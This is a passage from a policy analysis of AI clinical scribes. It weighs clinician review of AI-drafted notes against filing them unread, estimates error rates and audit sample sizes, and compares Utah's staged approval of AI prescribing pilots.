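For that reason, Atiku wants organisations to include review time in the business case for buying a scribe. Two minutes per note for 20 patients is 40 minutes a day. A hospital that budgets for this time will project a smaller saving, but its estimate will better reflect the cost of safe use. The business case should also cover patients who refuse recording. Saskatchewan's privacy commissioner already asks whether staff are available to write notes manually for them.

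NHS England tells adopters to confirm that a scribe works for people with different accents, but Atiku found no stated threshold at which poor performance should stop its use. Atiku suggests testing scribes on local accents and speech conditions before deployment, and restricting their use if notes for one group have materially more missed negations or corrections than the local norm. A clinic could then write those patients' notes manually while the vendor fixed the problem.

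Nobody seems to have tested whether a defined standard or protected time leads clinicians to catch more errors. Setting aside the time is feasible, though. NHS England describes a health care provider, City Health Care Partnership, that turned time saved by its scribe into protected time for staff education and training. A clinic could likewise reserve some of the saved time for checking notes before filling it with more appointments.

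## When a note could be filed without individual review

No health system seems to have announced that it files ordinary clinical notes without review. Cleveland Clinic gives patients AI-drafted summaries as they leave appointments, but a physician reviews every one first, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How 3 systems use AI notes to help patients*. Arguments about autonomous notes are therefore mostly about what could happen, and the closest real experiments are in prescribing.

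### The case for filing drafts unread

Supporters of autonomous use can point out that clinicians' current review is often shallow. Slides hosted by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe a scribe that leaves out a symptom and a physician who signs the note in five seconds between patients. Reviewers in experiments had more time and still missed about half of the errors or more. If a signature adds so little protection, a hospital could stop requiring it with little loss of safety and save clinicians some time. It could also label the note "not checked by a clinician", which is more honest than having a clinician sign a draft without reading it.

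Revision doesn't always improve a draft. In the Korean study of discharge notes, the unedited drafts scored higher on completeness than the ones doctors had revised.

Notes that people write contain mistakes too, so an unread draft shouldn't be compared with a perfect note. "Errors slip through the chart at all times," Small told Becker's Hospital Review after the New York University study of hospital summaries. He was warning hospitals to stay alert, not arguing for less review.

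Models are also improving, and many published error rates come from 2023 and 2024 models. Future scribes may receive more information, too. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which scribes with vision omitted fewer facts from simulated medication histories. But in their own census, 31% of notes from commercial scribes in the summer of 2026 had a verified error, so better models haven't yet removed the problem.

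Few people seem to argue publicly for filing ordinary notes without individual review. Advocates of autonomous AI mostly talk about treatment. ALEC, an American group that drafts model laws for state legislatures, has written a *Clinical AI Services Act* that would set up an Advisory Board of Autonomous Clinical Practice. Luis Wenus, who runs the prescribing company Nolla Health, argues that AI can reach people who would otherwise go without care. His argument is weaker for notes, because a patient whose visit needs a note has already seen a clinician. Filing notes unread would widen access only if clinicians used the saved time to see more people.

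### The case for keeping a person on every note

The treating clinician knows things the model was never given. Edits that add such information, called ungrounded edits, may appear in a third to a half of edited notes. A better model can't supply a suspicion the doctor kept to herself, so it will be missing from the note if nobody opens the draft.

Software is also poor at detecting omissions in a draft, so a hospital can't simply replace the doctor's review with a check by a second model. Good average quality can also hide problems in one type of note. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro cite a project in which experts rated most AI drafts positively but judged that about one in six pre-anaesthesia assessments would harm clinical decisions.

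Filing a note without individual review also raises the question of who is accountable for it. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is also about "judgment, context, and accountability". He was objecting to automatic prescription renewals, but the point about accountability applies at least as well to a note that no clinician has seen. Mississippi's *House Bill 1717*, as introduced, would require a licensed clinician to approve any AI output that materially contributes to a clinical note, and a tamper-resistant log of who approved it.

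Removing the reviewer wouldn't clarify who is responsible for a note. In *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) write that under American malpractice law, physicians can be liable both for following harmful AI advice and for ignoring helpful advice. Some legal scholars want liability to depend on how autonomous the system is. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues object that people disagree about where assistance ends and autonomy begins. Their 20 interviewees, who included developers and physicians, didn't share a definition of "agentic" AI.

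Reviewers miss many errors, which is a reason to doubt that a signed note is accurate. But a reviewer who catches a third of the dangerous errors still protects some patients. Whether review is worth the effort depends on a few quantities that hospitals could measure.

### When review helps and when it doesn't

Suppose a share p of drafts contains a serious error, reviewers correct a share c of those drafts, and editing introduces a new serious error in a share e of notes. The share of signed notes with a serious error is then about

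p(1 − c) + e

If nobody reviews the drafts, the share is p. Review therefore lowers the error rate only when pc is larger than e, meaning reviewers remove more errors than they add. The formula is approximate because it counts twice any note that keeps an old error and gains a new one, but such notes are rare when the rates are low.

The inputs in this table are illustrative, and e is 0.5% throughout.

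| Drafts with a serious error (p) | Share corrected (c) | Wrong notes per 10,000 if signed after review | Wrong notes per 10,000 if filed unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 100 | 500 |
| 5% | 30% | 400 | 500 |
| 0.5% | 90% | 55 | 50 |
| 0.5% | 30% | 85 | 50 |

Careful review of error-prone drafts prevents 400 wrong notes, while careless review prevents only 100. When the drafts are much better, even careful doctors in this example introduce slightly more errors than they remove.

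That result depends heavily on e, which nobody seems to have measured for ambient scribes. It may also fall as drafts improve, because doctors would make fewer changes and so fewer mistakes. If e fell to 0.05%, careless review of the better drafts would leave 40 wrong notes per 10,000 instead of 50. At one minute per note, review would take about 17 hours of doctors' time for each wrong note prevented.

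We have rough evidence for the other inputs. Physicians in the pilot by Taylor and colleagues reported a serious error in 5.3% of drafts in 2024. Physicians in the planted-error study corrected about a third of the errors in portal messages. Combining these figures would give only a guess about notes, because they come from different tasks.

The formula also treats all errors alike, which understates the value of the clinician's review. Suppose 0.5% of drafts misreport the conversation, and reviewers fix 30% of those. Another 2% are dangerous because the model never received some information, such as a late potassium result, and reviewers fix 90% of those because they know about it. With e at 0.5%, review leaves 105 wrong notes per 10,000, while filing unread leaves 250. A hospital that counted only disagreements with the transcript would wrongly conclude that review was making its notes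 worse.

### How many clean notes release would take

Before filing notes unread, a hospital would want to know that serious errors are rare. Suppose independent checkers examine n drafts and find none. If the true error rate is r, the chance of that result is

(1 − r)ⁿ

If all n reviewed notes are clean, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is the rate at which the chance of that result falls to 5%. For low rates, the bound is about 3/n. A bound of 1 in 1,000 therefore requires about 3,000 clean notes, since 0.999^3000 is just under 5%.

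A single serious error among the 3,000 notes raises the number needed to about 4,700. A product has to be much better than the standard to pass reliably. If its true rate of serious errors is 1 in 3,000, it has only a 37% chance of producing 3,000 notes in a row without one. Even at 1 in 10,000, it would fail about a quarter of the time. At the rate physicians reported in the 2024 pilot, about 160 of 3,000 drafts would contain serious errors.

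Collecting enough notes is much easier than checking them. The 31 physicians in that pilot produced 7,545 notes in two months, but checking 3,000 would take 570 hours at the 11.4 minutes per review that Bedi and colleagues recorded. Those reviewers also found only half of the omissions. If checkers would miss half of the serious errors, the hospital would need about 6,000 notes in which they found none to establish the same bound. Checkers would also need to ask the treating clinician about late results and examinations done without speaking, since a recording can't reveal those errors.

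The bound applies only to the mix of patients in the sample. If 60 of the 3,000 visits used an interpreter and all 60 notes were clean, the error rate for such visits could still be as high as 5%. The bound also applies only to the version of the scribe that the hospital tested. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro point out that a vendor may update or retrain a scribe's underlying model, and they suggest periodic re-evaluation when that happens. A hospital might accept a smaller test after a minor change, but it couldn't assume that the old result still held.

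One in 1,000 may be too strict a standard. If a careful study showed that 4% of signed notes have serious errors, a hospital could reasonably ask only that the rate in unread drafts stay below 1%. Showing that would take checking about 300 drafts and finding no serious errors. A hospital can't choose this standard sensibly until someone measures the error rate in signed notes the same way.

### Schemes between full review and none

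A hospital could require the doctor to review only the riskiest parts of a note (the medicines, allergies, diagnoses and plan) and let the software file the rest. This directs the doctor's attention to where a wrong word is most dangerous, but it can miss serious omissions elsewhere. In the pilot by Taylor and colleagues, one draft left out the patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medicine. The physician rated the error 4 out of 5. Most of that information belongs in the history, which the doctor wouldn't have to read under this rule.

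Notes could also be selected for filing without review by type of visit. A routine blood pressure check is a better candidate than a first cancer consultation. But the amount of editing is a poor guide to which visits' notes are safe to file unread. Ear, nose and throat doctors in the pilot changed a median of 34.4% of the words, compared with 8.3% in family practice, but usually reported no errors in the drafts they rated. They may have been adding specialist detail or rewriting to taste, and the samples were small.

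An automated check could decide which notes a doctor reviews, as in the routing system that Fatehi and colleagues tested. Passing shows only that a note satisfies the checklist, so a hospital would have to audit the notes that pass as well as those that fail.

A sampled audit can detect a large rise in the error rate but will often miss a small one. Suppose a hospital files 10,000 notes a month and checks 500 at random. If an update raises the serious error rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the sample has a 99% chance of containing at least one error, but about 95 of the unchecked notes will also have errors. A rise to 3 in 1,000 is much harder to recognise because the sample would contain only one or two errors on average, and even at the old rate, about four monthly samples in ten would contain at least one.

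With delayed review, a doctor still reads every note, and the main questions are how soon they read it and who acts on it before then. Delay is already common. In the 2024 pilot, physicians started assessing a quarter of the drafts more than 21 hours after the visit. A hospital could file unreviewed notes with a visible warning and stop the software from sending prescriptions or referrals based on them until the doctor has signed. This would limit the harm if someone read a note before its review, but the doctor would remember less of the visit by the time they checked it.

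Patients could check some facts that doctors have trouble verifying. Before leaving, a patient might review a short list of her medicines, doses, allergies and next steps, and correct her sertraline dose from 50 mg to 100 mg. She can't judge whether the examination findings are right, and she may be too ill to read the list or may not know her doses. Patient checking works better alongside the doctor's review than in place of it.

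### Utah's staged approval of AI prescribing

Hospitals could also begin with full review and loosen it as evidence builds up. Utah is trying this with prescriptions. In October, Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the state had approved Nolla Health's AI to prescribe for acne, with three stages of physician review. Adults answer a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. The software can choose only from approved topical treatments and can't treat severe acne.

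Utah has a similar arrangement with Legion Health, whose AI renews existing prescriptions for conditions such as depression. The table combines the stages for Nolla, taken from ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), with those for Legion, taken from the Utah Office of AI Policy.

| | Nolla, new acne prescriptions | Legion, psychiatric renewals |
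|---|---|---|
| Physicians check before the prescription goes out | First 100 patients | First 250 requests |
| Physicians check every case afterwards | Up to 500 patients | Next 1,000 requests |
| Physicians check a sample | 10% each month | Random monthly sample |
| Agreement with physicians needed to advance | 95% | Over 98%, then over 99% |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes weekly sampling in the last stage of the Nolla pilot, while the company and the state describe monthly sampling. Nolla also needs written approval from the state and must have no serious adverse events before it can advance.

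The samples are small by the standard of the previous calculation. Finding no serious adverse events in 100 patients rules out only rates above about 3%, and finding none in 500 rules out only rates above 0.6%. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true agreement rate could plausibly be as low as 89%. Automation bias could also inflate agreement, because the software proposes each prescription before the physicians approve it. These limits may be acceptable for a mild skin cream, because a wrong choice usually does little harm.

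Utah's rules for restoring physician review are at least as useful as its rules for reducing it. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a severe adverse event or critical system failure immediately pauses autonomous prescribing and returns the pilot to full physician review. The state has also tightened a requirement during a pilot. Doctronic, another prescription-renewal company, originally had to complete 250 prescriptions in total before advancing. It now has to complete 250 in each group of medicines, so a good record with one group can't qualify another. A hospital could likewise set a separate requirement for notes from each specialty.

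In an April 2026 letter, Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*). Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The board has since set up a working group that discusses new proposals with the state.

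Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania said that Utah's Doctronic pilot in effect gave a medical licence to something that isn't human. But Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that Bressman and other experts don't necessarily oppose AI prescribing but want it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

There is little evidence yet on the results of staged release. About three months after Doctronic's launch, a physician or other licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents at that point, but also no robust evidence of benefits.

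### How prescribing differs from documentation

In several ways, removing individual review is harder to start with notes than with prescriptions, even though a wrong prescription can hurt a patient directly and a wrong note usually does harm through someone who reads it later.

Nolla's software chooses from a short list of drugs, so the state can forbid a dangerous one outright. The same approach would not work for a scribe, which can write almost anything, because no list of permitted sentences would cover a day in general practice. Nolla can also refuse patients who are pregnant or have severe acne. A scribe could be set up to skip notes for complicated visits, but it would first have to detect which visits were complicated.

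The reviewing physician in Utah can look at the same photographs and answers as the software, but someone auditing a clinical note can't recover examination findings the doctor didn't say aloud or what the doctor was thinking. Agreement between the auditor and the software is therefore weaker evidence that the note is correct, because both may lack the same fact.

Errors in notes also take longer to show. An acne patient whose skin reacts badly will probably notice within days or weeks. A penicillin allergy left out of a note may do no harm until a colleague prescribes penicillin three years later. A hospital that moves a scribe to the next stage after three months without serious adverse events would be unlikely to catch that omission, so it would need to count errors in the notes themselves.

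Utah keeps a licensed physician's name on every prescription and requires companies to self-insure or buy insurance for harm the AI causes. A hospital could name a physician for its unread notes and make the vendor carry insurance, which would help an injured patient get compensation. Naming a physician would achieve less unless that person could set the audit rate, see the errors and switch the system back to full review.
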